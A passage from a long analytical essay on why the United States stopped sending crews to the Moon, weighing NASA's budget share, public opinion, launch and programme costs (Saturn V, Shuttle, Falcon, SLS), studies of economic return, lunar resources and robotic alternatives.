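The usual measure of NASA's priority is its share of all federal spending, which is now 0.36 per cent. Logsdon prefers its share of non-defence discretionary spending, the civilian money that Congress votes each year. This excludes pensions and medical benefits that the government must pay by law. These benefits have grown so much that NASA's share of all spending would have fallen even if Congress had treated it like other civilian agencies.

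By this measure, NASA's share fell from 19 per cent in 1966 to just above 8 when Nixon took office, and to about 6 by the middle of 1973. It stayed between 6 and 4 per cent from 1977 to 2002, and between 4 and 3 per cent from then until 2014, when Logsdon was writing. The decline was interrupted once, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when money for the space station and for recovery from the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* brought NASA back to 6 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *NASA's Strategic Direction and the Need for a National Consensus* (2012).

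NASA's falling share of the federal budget overstates how much poorer the agency became. In 2011 prices, its budget peaked at $37 billion in the mid-1960s and averaged $18.4 billion from 1997 to 2011. It kept about half of its money while its share fell to roughly a sixth of what it had been. The falling share shows that other civilian programmes grew relative to NASA, but not that NASA was too poor to fly beyond low Earth orbit, particularly when the Shuttle and the station were taking up so much of its budget.

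### Johnson, Vietnam and social spending

NASA lost thirteen points between 1966 and 1973, eleven of them before Nixon took office. Most of the decline therefore happened under Johnson, too early for the doctrine to explain it.

Logsdon replies that Johnson reduced NASA's share by putting off a decision on what should follow Apollo, whereas Nixon deliberately lowered the priority of space. That seems a fair description of what they intended. But Johnson also chose to leave NASA without a new programme for three years while its contractors finished the old one, and a president who still gave space in general the highest priority would have been unlikely to do that. More likely, the special priority had only ever covered the first landing, which Johnson continued to fund. If so, Nixon's statement described a change that had largely happened already.

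The doctrine explains the long gap in crewed lunar missions better than it explains why they ended. From 1970, anyone who wanted to return to the Moon had to compete with other programmes for money every year. Logsdon thinks most later presidents have accepted this arrangement.

People most often name Vietnam and social programmes as NASA's rivals for federal money. Launius quotes *Newsweek*, which in the later 1960s blamed the war and "the desperate conditions of the nation's poor and its cities" for the decline of the space programme. The war may well have squeezed civilian spending as a whole, but that alone would not have reduced NASA's share of it. If NASA gets $19 of every $100 in civilian spending and a war forces the government to cut every programme by a fifth, NASA gets $15.20 out of $80, which is still 19 per cent. NASA's share fell to 8 per cent because it lost ground to other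 civilian programmes, and it did not recover after American troops left Vietnam in 1973. By the removal test, the war was at most one of several obstacles, although by 1973 the country also had no Moon rocket in production.

Social and other civilian programmes are more plausible competitors for NASA's money. The National Research Council estimates that NASA's budget fell by 60 per cent after Apollo, allowing for inflation. If all other civilian spending had stayed the same, this would have cut NASA's share of civilian spending from 19 per cent to about 9. The share settled at about 4 per cent in the 1970s, so the rest of civilian spending must have roughly doubled. This rough calculation from rounded figures does not show that money cut from NASA paid for any of the growth, since Congress could have financed new programmes through taxes or borrowing. But it does show that the government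 was willing to spend much more on civilian purposes while it was spending less on space, so a general shortage of money is a poor explanation for NASA's decline.

In a 1960s poll in six American cities, people ranked five other issues above space. Launius says most seemed to put pollution, job training, national beautification and poverty first.

### Half a century of warming opinion

Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on space exploration. According to The New Atlantis, the share who answered "too much" fell from 59 per cent in 1973 to about 40 per cent in the early 1980s and 24 per cent in 2021, when about as many answered "too little". NASA's share of the federal budget fell even as this opposition faded, which suggests that public hostility was not what kept it down.

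Public opinion of NASA's budget may have warmed partly because of the cuts, since people who thought the budget too large in 1973 had less to object to once it had shrunk. People also overestimated NASA's funding, guessing on average in 1997 that it received 20 per cent of the federal budget when it received less than 1 per cent.

Cost still affects public support too. In a 2019 CBS poll, 71 per cent of Americans favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon, but only 45 per cent thought an extra $1.6 billion to do it by 2024 would be a good use of money, and 52 per cent thought it would be better spent elsewhere. In a 2021 survey, only a third called sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars a priority. The government kept funding Artemis anyway, much as it had funded Apollo.

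In an Ipsos poll taken just after Artemis II launched in April 2026, 62 per cent of Americans said the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, and 34 per cent said they were not (Edwards-Levy, 2026, *Would you go to the moon?*). That is a larger majority than Apollo had in the month of the first landing. The White House nonetheless proposed cutting NASA's budget from $24.4 billion to $18.8 billion for 2027, according to The Planetary Society.

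## The cost of launch and of a lunar mission

Americans liked Apollo less when pollsters told them what it cost, and some engineers blame cost for the halt. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, quotes a 1996 space mission handbook's description of high launch costs as "the greatest limiting factor" in exploring and exploiting space. On this view, nobody could afford to carry on because a Moon landing needs a great deal of mass in orbit and each kilogram costs thousands of dollars to put there.

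People who argue this way tend to mix up three costs. The cost per kilogram is the cost of a launch divided by the payload mass the rocket can put into low Earth orbit. The marginal cost is what one more flight adds. The programme cost is the total, including design work, factories and launch pads.

A rocket's average cost per flight can be far higher than the cost of building one more. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending on the Saturn V at $6.6 billion in the money of the time, or about $510 million for each of its 13 flights. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021) gives the cost of a single Saturn V as $110 million in 1970 dollars, less than a quarter of that. The average is the relevant figure for a president deciding in 1961 whether to build such a rocket at all, while the cost of a single rocket is closer to what mattered in 1968,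 when Webb was deciding whether to order a sixteenth.

### Why a landing needs so much mass in orbit

A spacecraft has to carry the propellant for every change of speed it will make later, and the propellant for the early burns has to push the propellant for the late ones. The rocket equation gives the result for a single burn:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Leaving low Earth orbit for the Moon takes a change in velocity of about 3.1 kilometres per second. A hydrogen-and-oxygen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.2 kilometres per second, so the spacecraft's mass before the burn must be about 2.1 times its mass after. More than half of the mass that reaches orbit is therefore propellant for this first burn.

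Then the crew has to slow down to enter lunar orbit, slow down again to land, take off, and leave for home. The Moon has no atmosphere to brake against, so engines have to do all of this. The four burns add up to about 5.8 kilometres per second, and the propellants Apollo used for them have an exhaust speed of only about 3.05 kilometres per second, which gives a mass ratio of about 6.7. Multiplying the two ratios shows that each tonne taken to the lunar surface and back needs about 14 tonnes in low Earth orbit, even if the tanks and engines weigh nothing.

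Apollo avoided part of the problem by leaving the capsule and the propellant for the journey home in lunar orbit while a smaller craft landed. Even so, each Saturn V launched up to 140 tonnes into Earth orbit, and only a capsule of less than six tonnes came home. By contrast, a crew returning from the International Space Station needs only a small push from its engines, because the atmosphere does the rest of the braking. Likewise, Jones argues in *The Impact of Lower Launch Cost on Space Life Support* that supplying a lunar base would cost much more than supplying a station in low Earth orbit, because the cargo needs propulsion for the transit and the descent.

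The launch price per kilogram matters more for a mission to the Moon than for one to low Earth orbit. At Apollo's scale, every extra $1,000 per kilogram adds $140 million to the cost of a landing.

### The price of 140 tonnes

We can calculate from Jones's figures what launching Apollo's 140 tonnes would cost on other rockets. Amounts in this table are in 2018 dollars.

| Rocket | Payload to low Earth orbit | Cost per launch | Cost per kilogram | Cost of 140 tonnes |
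|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 140 tonnes | $728 million | $5,200 | $0.73 billion |
| Space Shuttle | 27.5 tonnes | $1,697 million | $61,700 | $8.6 billion |
| Falcon 9 | 22.8 tonnes | $62 million | $2,720 | $0.38 billion |
| Falcon Heavy | 63.8 tonnes | $90 million | $1,410 | $0.20 billion |

Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy are SpaceX rockets that first flew in 2010 and 2018. People often quote $54,500 per kilogram for the Shuttle, which would put the cost of launching the 140 tonnes at $7.6 billion. Jones gives that number too, but it is based on a cost of $1.5 billion per flight that he had not adjusted for inflation, so it is not comparable with the 2018 prices of the other rockets. The last column assumes that NASA could buy fractions of a launch. In practice it would need six Shuttle flights, seven Falcon 9s or three Falcon Heavies.

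These figures are rougher than they look. Jones took the Saturn V's cost from an article on Universe Today, a popular astronomy site. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* assumes a payload of 108 tonnes and gets $6,300 per kilogram in 2015 dollars. The SpaceX figures are an advertised price divided by a maximum payload. They are probably too low, because SpaceX can lift the maximum only by throwing away boosters that it normally recovers and reuses.

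The comparison between the Saturn V and the Shuttle has a bigger problem. Jones's Shuttle figure comes from an article about the programme's lifetime cost, so it includes development. His Saturn V figure is about what $110 million in 1970 comes to after inflation, so it seems to cover only building the rocket. Spreading the $6.6 billion over the thirteen flights raises the Saturn V's cost more than fourfold, to around $24,000 per kilogram. The Shuttle then costs about two and a half times as much per kilogram, instead of twelve times.

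The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to buy another rocket, though, and by that measure heavy launch was cheaper than it had ever been when the United States stopped going to the Moon. Vanguard, a small American rocket of the late 1950s, cost about 170 times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V. In Jones's table, only three Soviet rockets and the two Falcons are cheaper than the Saturn V. The change test counts against launch cost as an explanation, because the price had fallen steeply just before the United States stopped buying the rockets.

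### The stall after the Saturn V

Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025 and estimated each year's average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit, in 2024 dollars. The average fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s. After NASA retired the Saturn V, it rose slightly, then stayed about level until the early 1990s. By 2025 it was $3,868.

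The average of $20,000 per kilogram is higher than the Saturn V's $5,200 because Terzi and Nicoli count every launch, while Jones gives each type of rocket one figure, however often it flew. Earlier researchers, Nicoli told Space.com in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, "considered the cost of the rockets, but not how much they launched". If one Saturn V flew at $5,200 per kilogram in the same year as nineteen small rockets at $25,000, the average across all twenty launches would be about $24,000.

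Terzi and Nicoli also use 2024 dollars and leave out development costs, which Jones's Shuttle figure includes. But Jones, like them, found little change in launch costs between 1970 and 2000. The rockets that first flew in that period average $18,500 per kilogram in his table.

Launch costs stopped falling too late to explain why crewed lunar missions ended. Between 1968 and January 1970, when NASA decided to stop making Saturn Vs, the average cost of launch was still falling. Officials could in principle have foreseen the stall, but forecasts at the time predicted further declines. According to *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion*, most experts in the early 1970s expected launch to cost about $2,200 per kilogram within a few years, with a further fall to $400 to $600 expected by the 1980s (all in 2015 dollars). The Shuttle ended up costing roughly a hundred times the 1980s forecast.

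If these forecasts influenced anyone, they were a reason to wait. An official who believed them would have seen little sense in buying more Saturn Vs at $6,300 per kilogram while expecting a rocket ten times cheaper. The expectation of cheap launch may therefore have done more to end the Moon flights than the actual cost of launch did.

It also seems likely that the ending helped to cause the stall. Terzi and Nicoli found that launch follows Wright's law, a pattern that the engineer Theodore Wright noticed in aircraft manufacture in 1936. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time the cumulative total doubles:

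average cost = constant × (total mass launched so far)^(−0.34)

Each doubling of the total mass launched cuts the cost by about 21 per cent, since 2^(−0.34) is about 0.79. When less mass is launched each year, the next doubling takes longer to reach.

Terzi and Nicoli also split the fall in launch costs into the part due to rocket families getting cheaper and the part due to payloads moving to cheaper families. Before 1995 the whole fall came from payloads moving to cheaper families, while costs within families rose. If so, retiring the Saturn V, one of the cheapest rockets, ought to have slowed the fall. But this is an inference from timing. Terzi and Nicoli did not estimate what the average cost would have been if the Saturn V had kept flying, and its thirteen flights were few among all the American and Soviet launches of those years.

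### Apollo with free rockets

Another way to test the argument is to ask how much NASA would have saved if the rockets had cost nothing. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went through NASA's budget submissions to Congress for the years 1961 to 1974 and pieced together what Apollo cost. His total is $25.8 billion in the money of the time, within 1.6 per cent of what NASA told Congress in 1973. (The figure of about $20 billion that people often quote leaves out ground facilities and civil servants' salaries.)

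Launch vehicles accounted for $9.4 billion of Apollo's $25.8 billion cost. The spacecraft cost $8.1 billion, development and operations $3.1 billion, and facilities, salaries and overheads $5.2 billion. Even if the rockets had been free, Apollo would have cost $16.4 billion, nearly two thirds of the total.

This probably understates what launch cost. Some of the $5.2 billion paid for things like launch pads and rocket test stands, which NASA needed only because it had rockets. But even if all of it counted as launch, $11.2 billion would remain, or 43 per cent. Expensive launch also makes spacecraft more expensive. When each kilogram costs thousands of dollars to launch, engineers spend a lot on making things lighter, and the result is often fragile, so they spend more on testing it. The 1996 handbook makes this point and suggests that cheaper launch would allow heavier, sturdier and cheaper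 spacecraft. So free rockets would have cut some of the $8.1 billion as well, though the accounts don't show how much.

NASA came close to testing this in September 1970, when Paine cancelled two landings for which it already had the rockets. According to NASA's chronology, *The Apollo Spacecraft*, the cancellations cut that fiscal year's Apollo budget by $42.1 million, to $914.4 million. The cut was about 4 per cent of the Apollo budget and little more than 1 per cent of NASA's total of $3.27 billion.

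The eventual saving was larger, because NASA would have had to keep its launch teams, flight controllers and tracking stations going for longer. At one flight every six months, two more landings would have taken about another year. If that year had cost as much as the 1971 budget provided, cancelling the flights saved about $900 million. The real figure is probably well below this, since the 1971 budget also paid for unfinished equipment.

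The two landings that NASA gave up would have cost at most about $900 million, or 3.5 per cent of Apollo's total cost. That is about $450 million each, compared with $4.3 billion for each of the six landings when the whole programme's cost is divided among them. The programme was ruinously expensive, but Paine was cutting only a small amount from a tight budget when he gave up the last two landings.

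### Falcon Heavy and the Space Launch System

Cheaper launch did not bring people back to the Moon, which suggests that the cost of launch was not what had kept them away. By Jones's figures, the Falcon 9 undercut the Saturn V in 2010. Falcon Heavy has been flying since 2018, and three of them could put more mass into orbit than a Saturn V did, for about $270 million. In the eight years after Falcon Heavy's first flight, nobody used it to send a crew to the Moon. The crew of Artemis II flew on the Space Launch System (SLS), one of the most expensive rockets in the world.

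The best-known estimate comes from *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions*, a November 2021 report by the agency's Office of Inspector General. It projected a cost of $4.1 billion for each launch of the Artemis rocket with its Orion capsule on the first four missions. According to CBS News, that includes about $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1 billion for Orion, $300 million for the service module that Europe supplies, and $568 million a year for ground systems. In January 2024, NASA's acting inspector general told Congress that each launch would cost at least $4.2 billion, on top of $42 billion for formulation and development, Columbia Gorge News reports.

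The SLS can put about 95 tonnes into low Earth orbit, at about $23,000 per kilogram for the rocket alone, more than four times the Saturn V's $5,200. The rocket accounts for only a little over half of the $4.1 billion cost of a flight. If SpaceX launched Orion for free, a flight would still cost about $1.9 billion, not including a lander. Carrying people or supplies in a capsule is expensive even when the rocket is cheap. Jones found that delivering cargo to the space station on a Falcon 9 cost about $25,000 per kilogram, nine times the rocket's price per kilogram to low Earth orbit, because the Dragon capsule adds its own cost and takes up much of the payload.

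The ground systems show why the cost of a flight depends so much on how often a rocket flies. If fixed costs are F dollars a year, the marginal cost is m, and there are n flights a year, the average cost per flight is

F ÷ n + m

The $4.1 billion includes only one year of ground systems, but Artemis I flew in November 2022 and Artemis II in April 2026, almost three and a half years apart. At $568 million a year, ground systems cost about $1.9 billion over that interval, so a realistic figure for Artemis II would be well above $4.1 billion. The Shuttle also had large fixed costs. A 1993 paper by an engineer, quoted by Jones, called the 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants needed to launch it a "marching army", and NASA had to pay them however often it flew.

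Including development costs widens the gap. NASA OIG (2023) put the cost of the SLS programme at $23.8 billion from 2012 to 2025. Divided between the two flights so far, that is almost $12 billion per flight, compared with the $2.2 billion it costs to build each rocket.

Artemis II still flew, despite all this and years of complaints from auditors. Martin, then NASA's inspector general, told Congress in March 2022 that the programme's costs were unsustainable. In August 2026 the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that NASA still had no life-cycle cost estimate for the Artemis III mission. So a president and Congress can pay for a very expensive rocket when they want the mission to happen.

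The removal test leaves some room for the cost argument, because a lunar mission needs more than a cheap rocket. A mission using Falcon Heavy would also have needed a lander and a way to assemble the mission in orbit from several launches, and eight years is not long to develop those. Cheap launch may also matter more to the landings that NASA is planning now, because SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, has to refuel in orbit before it leaves for the Moon, and refuelling takes further launches. Nobody had yet done this when NASA OIG's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) described the plan. Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram for Starship once it enters service.

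Cost could also stop the flights again. The same OIG report warned that Artemis's costs threatened its long-term sustainability, and gave the example of a second launch tower whose contract had grown from under $500 million to $1.4 billion. NASA now plans to cancel or repurpose four Artemis systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026). They include that tower and a more powerful upper stage for the SLS. Isaacman promised in an October 2026 speech that NASA would stop creating programmes that were "too costly to succeed" (text in Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, 2026).

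### How cost could prolong a gap it did not begin

Even if cost did not end crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit, it could still explain the long gap that followed, because a halt can begin for one reason and continue for another.

The cost argument is strongest when it separates marginal cost from programme cost. In 1970 another landing would have cost a few hundred million dollars, because the factories, the launch teams and several of the rockets already existed. Once NASA could no longer build Saturn Vs, anyone who wanted to go back had to pay for a new heavy rocket, a new lander and new people to fly them before the first crew could leave. Stopping the flights had raised the price of the next landing from a marginal cost to something like a programme cost.

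Restarting production of even one existing rocket component can be expensive. The SLS uses the RS-25, an engine from the Shuttle, and NASA projected that new ones would cost 30 per cent less to manufacture. But Scott, testifying to Congress for the inspector general's office, said the projection left out overheads and the cost of restarting production, which the auditors put at $2.3 billion.

This version passes the timing test, and it passes the change test because the price governments faced did change. It also explains why cheaper launch did so little by itself. Falling prices per kilogram after 2010 reduced one part of the cost, but someone still had to pay for a new lander and a new capsule.

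The United States evidently could have afforded to return to the Moon. It flew the Shuttle 135 times at about $1.5 billion a flight, or some $200 billion in all. Apollo cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, by the Planetary Society's reckoning. The two sums use different methods of adjusting for inflation, so the comparison is loose, but over forty years the government seems to have spent money in low Earth orbit on the scale that a return to the Moon would have required. For some three decades after 1972, presidents and Congress never agreed that a return was worth the price.

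## The lack of economic return

A very expensive activity can go on for decades if it brings in more money than it costs. Companies keep laying expensive telephone cables across oceans because customers pay to use them. Apollo had no customers, and many people think this is the real reason the flights ended. On this view, the price of a landing mattered only because there was no income to offset it.

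A flight to the Moon could bring three kinds of return. It could earn income for whoever paid for it, as a cable does. It could benefit the wider economy, for example if a chip developed for a spacecraft made calculators cheaper, though most of that benefit would go to people who had not paid for the flight. It could also add to scientific knowledge, which few besides governments and charities will pay for. Only income can pay for the next flight without anyone having to persuade a government that it is worthwhile.

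The argument is that an activity that covers its own costs can continue whatever politicians think of it. Crewed flights to the Moon covered none of their costs, so they needed a funder who didn't expect repayment. Only the US government was willing and able to pay for them, and it did so mainly for prestige. When prestige became a weaker reason to pay, nobody else had a reason to take over the funding.

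A programme without an income depends on its funders' reasons for paying, and one with a single funder is especially vulnerable. Such programmes can still last. Armies earn nothing, and governments pay for them year after year.

### Satellites found customers

Communications satellites are a natural comparison because they began in the same years as crewed flight, with government money and some of the same rockets. An Atlas rocket put John Glenn into orbit in 1962, and from 1971 a later version launched satellites for Intelsat, an international organisation that sold telephone and television links.

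Hertzfeld's mid-1980s review, *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, traces how the communications satellite business grew. Engineers first sent data from satellites to the ground in the late 1950s, and the government launched many experimental communications satellites in the 1960s. By the late 1970s, private companies were designing satellites, buying launches and arranging their own finance and insurance.

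That took about twenty years, even though the companies were large, could borrow easily and already employed skilled engineers, and people were already buying telephone calls. Intelsat was selling transatlantic telephone circuits by 1965, seven years after the first experiments, but more than half a century after Apollo, nobody has found a comparable customer for sending people to the Moon. The lack of a market is therefore probably not explained by the Moon landings having lasted less than three and a half years.

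The satellite business has since grown enormously. At the end of 2020 there were 3,371 working satellites in orbit, according to Ex Terra's *Historic Number of Launches Powers Commercial Satellite Industry Growth* (2025). Five years later there were 14,266, and the commercial satellite industry, including ground equipment and services, earned $303 billion in 2025, or 71 per cent of the world's $429 billion in space revenue (Satellite Markets' *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth*). SpaceX's Starlink, which sells internet access, has 11,041 active satellites, nearly two-thirds of all those in orbit, according to Unmanned Airspace.

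Little of this was a return on Apollo. The National Research Council found that the satellite industries would not exist without early NASA and military work on rockets and satellites, but had benefited "only modestly, if at all" from human spaceflight.

A lack of income can explain why the Moon flights needed government support, but not why the government withdrew that support from them in particular. Satellites fit the economic explanation, since they earned income and kept growing while the Moon flights earned none and stopped. But the Shuttle did not pay for itself either, and it flew for thirty years. NASA also still builds robotic planetary probes, which have never earned anything.

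### Attempts to prove a wider benefit

In the 1970s, with its budget shrinking, NASA commissioned economists to show that its spending paid off for the country. The Midwest Research Institute reported in 1971 that the $29 billion NASA had spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, about seven dollars for each one spent. Its economists took the growth in American productivity, subtracted what they could explain by extra workers, machines, education and other factors, and credited most of the rest to research. They then assumed that a dollar of NASA's research raised productivity as much as any other dollar of research. The method would have given the same seven-to-one return for any agency, so it could not measure the value of NASA's work in particular.

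Chase Econometrics, a forecasting firm, tried to measure NASA's effect separately. *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976) summarises the firm's estimate that the historical rate of return was 43 per cent a year. The firm also predicted that if NASA spent an extra $1 billion every year from 1975, national output would be $23 billion higher by 1984, with $21 billion of that coming from better technology and productivity.

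*NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), by the US government's auditors at GAO, called Chase's study useful as exploratory research but said it "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were so large. Part of the problem, Hertzfeld explains, was that Chase had only about fifteen years of data, tried about sixty versions of its equation and kept the one it thought looked best. With so many attempts on so little data, one version could easily show a strong effect by chance.

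In 1980 NASA had Chase repeat the work with more years of data and more carefully constructed variables. This time the effect was not statistically different from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for an effect in 52 industries. It found a positive effect in 3, a negative effect in 33, and no effect it could distinguish from zero in the other 16. It did not conclude that NASA had harmed the 33 industries. The period it studied began in a boom and ended in a slump, which may have distorted the results.

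None of this shows that the benefit was zero. NASA's research spending was about a quarter of one per cent of national output, less than the margin of error in measuring that output. Hertzfeld compares the method to looking for a needle in a haystack with a pitchfork. Kraemer, the agency's own director of policy development, wrote in *NASA* (1999) that the claims of $7 to $14 back for each dollar "did not survive close scrutiny".

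Studies of particular inventions, or spin-offs, have been better received. The research firm Mathematica estimated how much sooner four technologies reached the market because NASA had helped to develop them. It put the benefit at $7 billion over ten years, $5 billion of it from integrated circuits, the chips used in computers. NASA's budget for 1975 was $3.2 billion. According to Hertzfeld, economists accepted this result more readily than the estimates for the whole economy because it covered only four cases and used a more traditional economic theory. But Mathematica chose four successes and did not count NASA's costs.

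Studying only the successes can greatly raise the estimated return. A later study by Hertzfeld covered 15 companies that had turned NASA's work in the life sciences into products. NASA had spent $64 million on the technologies involved, and the companies added $1.5 billion to the economy between 1975 and 1998, about 23 times as much. But that is only about 40 per cent of the roughly $3.7 billion NASA had spent on all its life sciences work since 1958. The true return probably lies between these two figures, because other companies must have benefited too.

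NASA credited its work with $75.6 billion of economic output in fiscal year 2023 (Smith, 2024, *NASA Report Reveals Space Exploration, Change Research Boosted Economic Activity*). That is about three times its budget, but most government spending produces some multiple of itself in economic output as contractors pay their workers and suppliers. Hertzfeld found that the short-term effects of space spending were much like those of other government spending.

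Two recent studies of the space race reach opposite conclusions about its economic return. Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) uses declassified CIA files on Soviet space technology to work out which skills a space programme needed, and old patents to identify the American counties and industries that already had those skills before the first Soviet satellite in 1957. This separates the effect of NASA's money from NASA's habit of spending it where industry was already strong. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview, they said that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent, but that other industries nearby did not benefit and productivity hardly changed. Each dollar raised output by about 30 cents, and the effect was not much larger by the early 1990s.

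*Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier* (Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo, 2025) examines the effect of space spending on the whole economy instead of on particular counties. It traces how later patents drew on space patents, directly or through other patents, and uses the results in a model of economic growth. It estimates that each dollar spent on space in the 1960s eventually raised output by $2.20 if future gains are discounted, and by $6 if they are not. It finds much weaker effects in later decades.

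Both results may be roughly right about what they measure. An idea that spreads across the country over thirty years will not show up as growth in one county's factories. But the larger estimate depends on the model, and one patent can cite another without drawing much on it. The disagreement matters less for the Moon flights than it seems to, because even if every dollar returned six, the gains went to the whole country over several decades and NASA could not spend them on another rocket. Neither study shows that the money did more good at NASA than it would have in another research programme.

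### Ice, helium-3 and Moon rocks

People have also proposed earning income on the Moon itself. The most developed proposal is to mine ice near the poles and split the water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Apollo's samples seemed almost completely dry, and spacecraft found no good evidence of ice until the 1990s, so nobody could have counted on it in 1970.

*Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (Metzger, 2023) explains why lunar fuel might be worth making. The customers would be companies moving satellites into high orbits. A rocket leaving the Earth can deliver about 2 per cent of its mass to the path to those orbits, while one leaving the Moon, where gravity is much weaker, can deliver about 48 per cent, or 24 times as much. Lunar fuel would therefore be cheaper than fuel launched from Earth if mining ice on the Moon, with machines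 shipped from Earth, multiplied the other costs by less than 24.

Researchers disagree about whether fuel from the Moon would be cheaper than fuel from Earth. One group that Metzger cites estimated that lunar fuel would cost 97 per cent more. Another group reworked that study with larger equipment on the surface and found that lunar fuel could be far cheaper. Metzger agrees with the more optimistic researchers and thinks some of the others chose transport systems that guaranteed a bad result.

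But his plan has no astronauts. Although he supports sending people to work on the Moon, he assumes that operators on Earth would run the machines by remote control. He writes that habitats, life support and radiation shielding would cost too much for fuel mining alone to justify. So mining lunar ice could become profitable without giving anyone a reason to pay for a crew.

Helium-3 is a rare form of helium that some physicists would like to use as fuel in fusion reactors. The Sun has been depositing it in the Moon's soil for billions of years, and Harrison Schmitt of Apollo 17 has long argued for mining it. But at a concentration of ten parts per billion, getting one kilogram would mean processing 100,000 tonnes of soil, and no power station yet runs on fusion. Helium-3 has a small market in scientific instruments and very cold refrigerators, but mining for that market would also suit machines.

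Moon rocks fetch high prices only because almost nobody can buy any. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three Soviet fragments weighing about 0.2 grams in total for $442,500, and in 2018 they sold again for $855,000. At the 1993 price per gram, the rocks from Apollo 17 would have been worth more than $200 billion, but a government selling them by the kilogram would have made the price collapse.

### Robots in place of astronauts

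If the return that mattered was knowledge, robots offered a cheaper way to get it. On 20 September 1970 the Soviet probe Luna 16 landed on the Moon and drilled into the soil. Four days later it delivered 101 grams to Earth, the first sample that a robot had brought back from another world. But Luna 16 does not explain why the United States decided to stop sending people, because Paine had already cancelled the last two landings on 2 September.

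However, American robots had been landing on the Moon since 1966 for much less money. NASA's Surveyor probes made five successful landings for $469 million, or about $94 million each. The average Apollo landing cost $4.3 billion, and an additional one cost up to $450 million in 1970.

Robots cost less per landing than astronauts, but astronauts returned lunar samples at a lower price per gram. Apollo 17's crew brought home about 110 kilograms, roughly 1,100 times as much as the Soviet robot Luna 16. If another Apollo landing had cost $450 million and returned as much as Apollo 17, a Luna 16 mission would have had to cost about $400,000 to match its price per gram. The Soviet Union didn't publish Luna 16's budget, but the rocket alone must have cost many times that.

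Astronauts also got far more done in a day than robots. Apollo 17's crew spent three days on the Moon, including 22 hours outside, and drove about 36 kilometres. The Soviet rover Lunokhod 1, which landed two months after Luna 16, took about ten months to cover 10.5 kilometres. On Mars, NASA's Opportunity rover took fourteen years to cover 45 kilometres. People also notice things they weren't told to look for. Schmitt, a geologist, spotted a patch of orange soil that turned out to be tiny beads of volcanic glass. The National Research Council thinks people still have an advantage over robots in exploration because they can notice the unexpected and search a landscape quickly.

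These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the astronauts did. Geologists learn less from the hundredth kilogram of samples from one site than from the first few grams from a new one, and Luna 16 landed in a region that no Apollo crew visited. In 2024 a Chinese robot, Chang'e 6, brought back nearly two kilograms from the far side of the Moon, where no person has landed. A signal also takes only about three seconds to reach the Moon and return, so operators on Earth can steer a machine there almost live, which they cannot do on Mars.

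The American military decided to replace people with machines. In the 1960s the Air Force planned the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small crewed station in low Earth orbit, but the government cancelled it in 1969. According to the National Research Council, cost and technical problems contributed to the cancellation, and as robots improved the Air Force had no compelling need for people on board.

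The Moon is different, because robots stopped landing there as well. After the Soviet probe Luna 24 collected a last sample in August 1976, no spacecraft made a controlled landing there until China's Chang'e 3 in December 2013. If governments had still wanted to study the Moon and had only switched to a cheaper method, they would have kept landing robots there. They sent their robots to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn instead. Governments were evidently willing to pay for science in space, but after the first few landings they preferred to study other places.

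### What the 2014 review concluded

In 2010 Congress asked for an independent study of the reasons for human spaceflight. The National Research Council published the study in 2014, after reviewing decades of official reports, inviting papers and collecting ideas on Twitter. The Council found no new reasons and sorted the existing ones into five practical and two aspirational reasons.

The practical reasons for human spaceflight were benefits to the economy, national security, the country's standing abroad, education and science. The committee accepted that human spaceflight had helped with each of them, at least a little, but other things could help too. Satellites serve national security without crews, and other research also produces inventions. The committee could not say whether human spaceflight did more for the economy than other government research, because nobody has a reliable way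 to compare them. It judged that any calculation of measurable benefits was "unlikely ever to demonstrate a positive economic return" on so large an investment. It thought that bringing resources back from space for use on Earth was highly speculative even with robots, and that sending people would make it even less profitable.

The aspirational reasons were a shared urge to explore and the survival of the human species, if people could one day live permanently away from Earth. Robots cannot fully satisfy either. But the committee could not say whether permanent settlements were possible, and it noted that not everyone believes people are destined to explore space.

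The committee thought that no single reason justified the cost and the risk to life. It suspected that advocates agreed, because they almost always offered several reasons at once. It still recommended continuing, mainly for the aspirational reasons, with the practical benefits as added support. This shows only that a reasonable person could choose to pay for exploration, whereas Kennedy had a reason that made him think he had to.

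### Why nothing replaced the first motive

Crewed exploration beyond low Earth orbit offered no economic return in 1961 either, and Kennedy's officials knew it, so the lack of a return cannot have triggered its end. By 1970 the balance of costs and benefits had, if anything, improved, because another landing had become fairly cheap and scientists had learned what to look for.

Supporters of the economic explanation can accept all this and argue, more modestly, that the lack of a return explains why no other motive took over once prestige had weakened. NASA's later experience supports this. It commissioned study after study to show that its spending produced an economic return, but its share of the budget did not recover. The scientists who wanted the remaining Apollo flights had no money to pay for them. Intelsat, by contrast, earned money from its satellites and did not depend on Nixon's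 interest in space.

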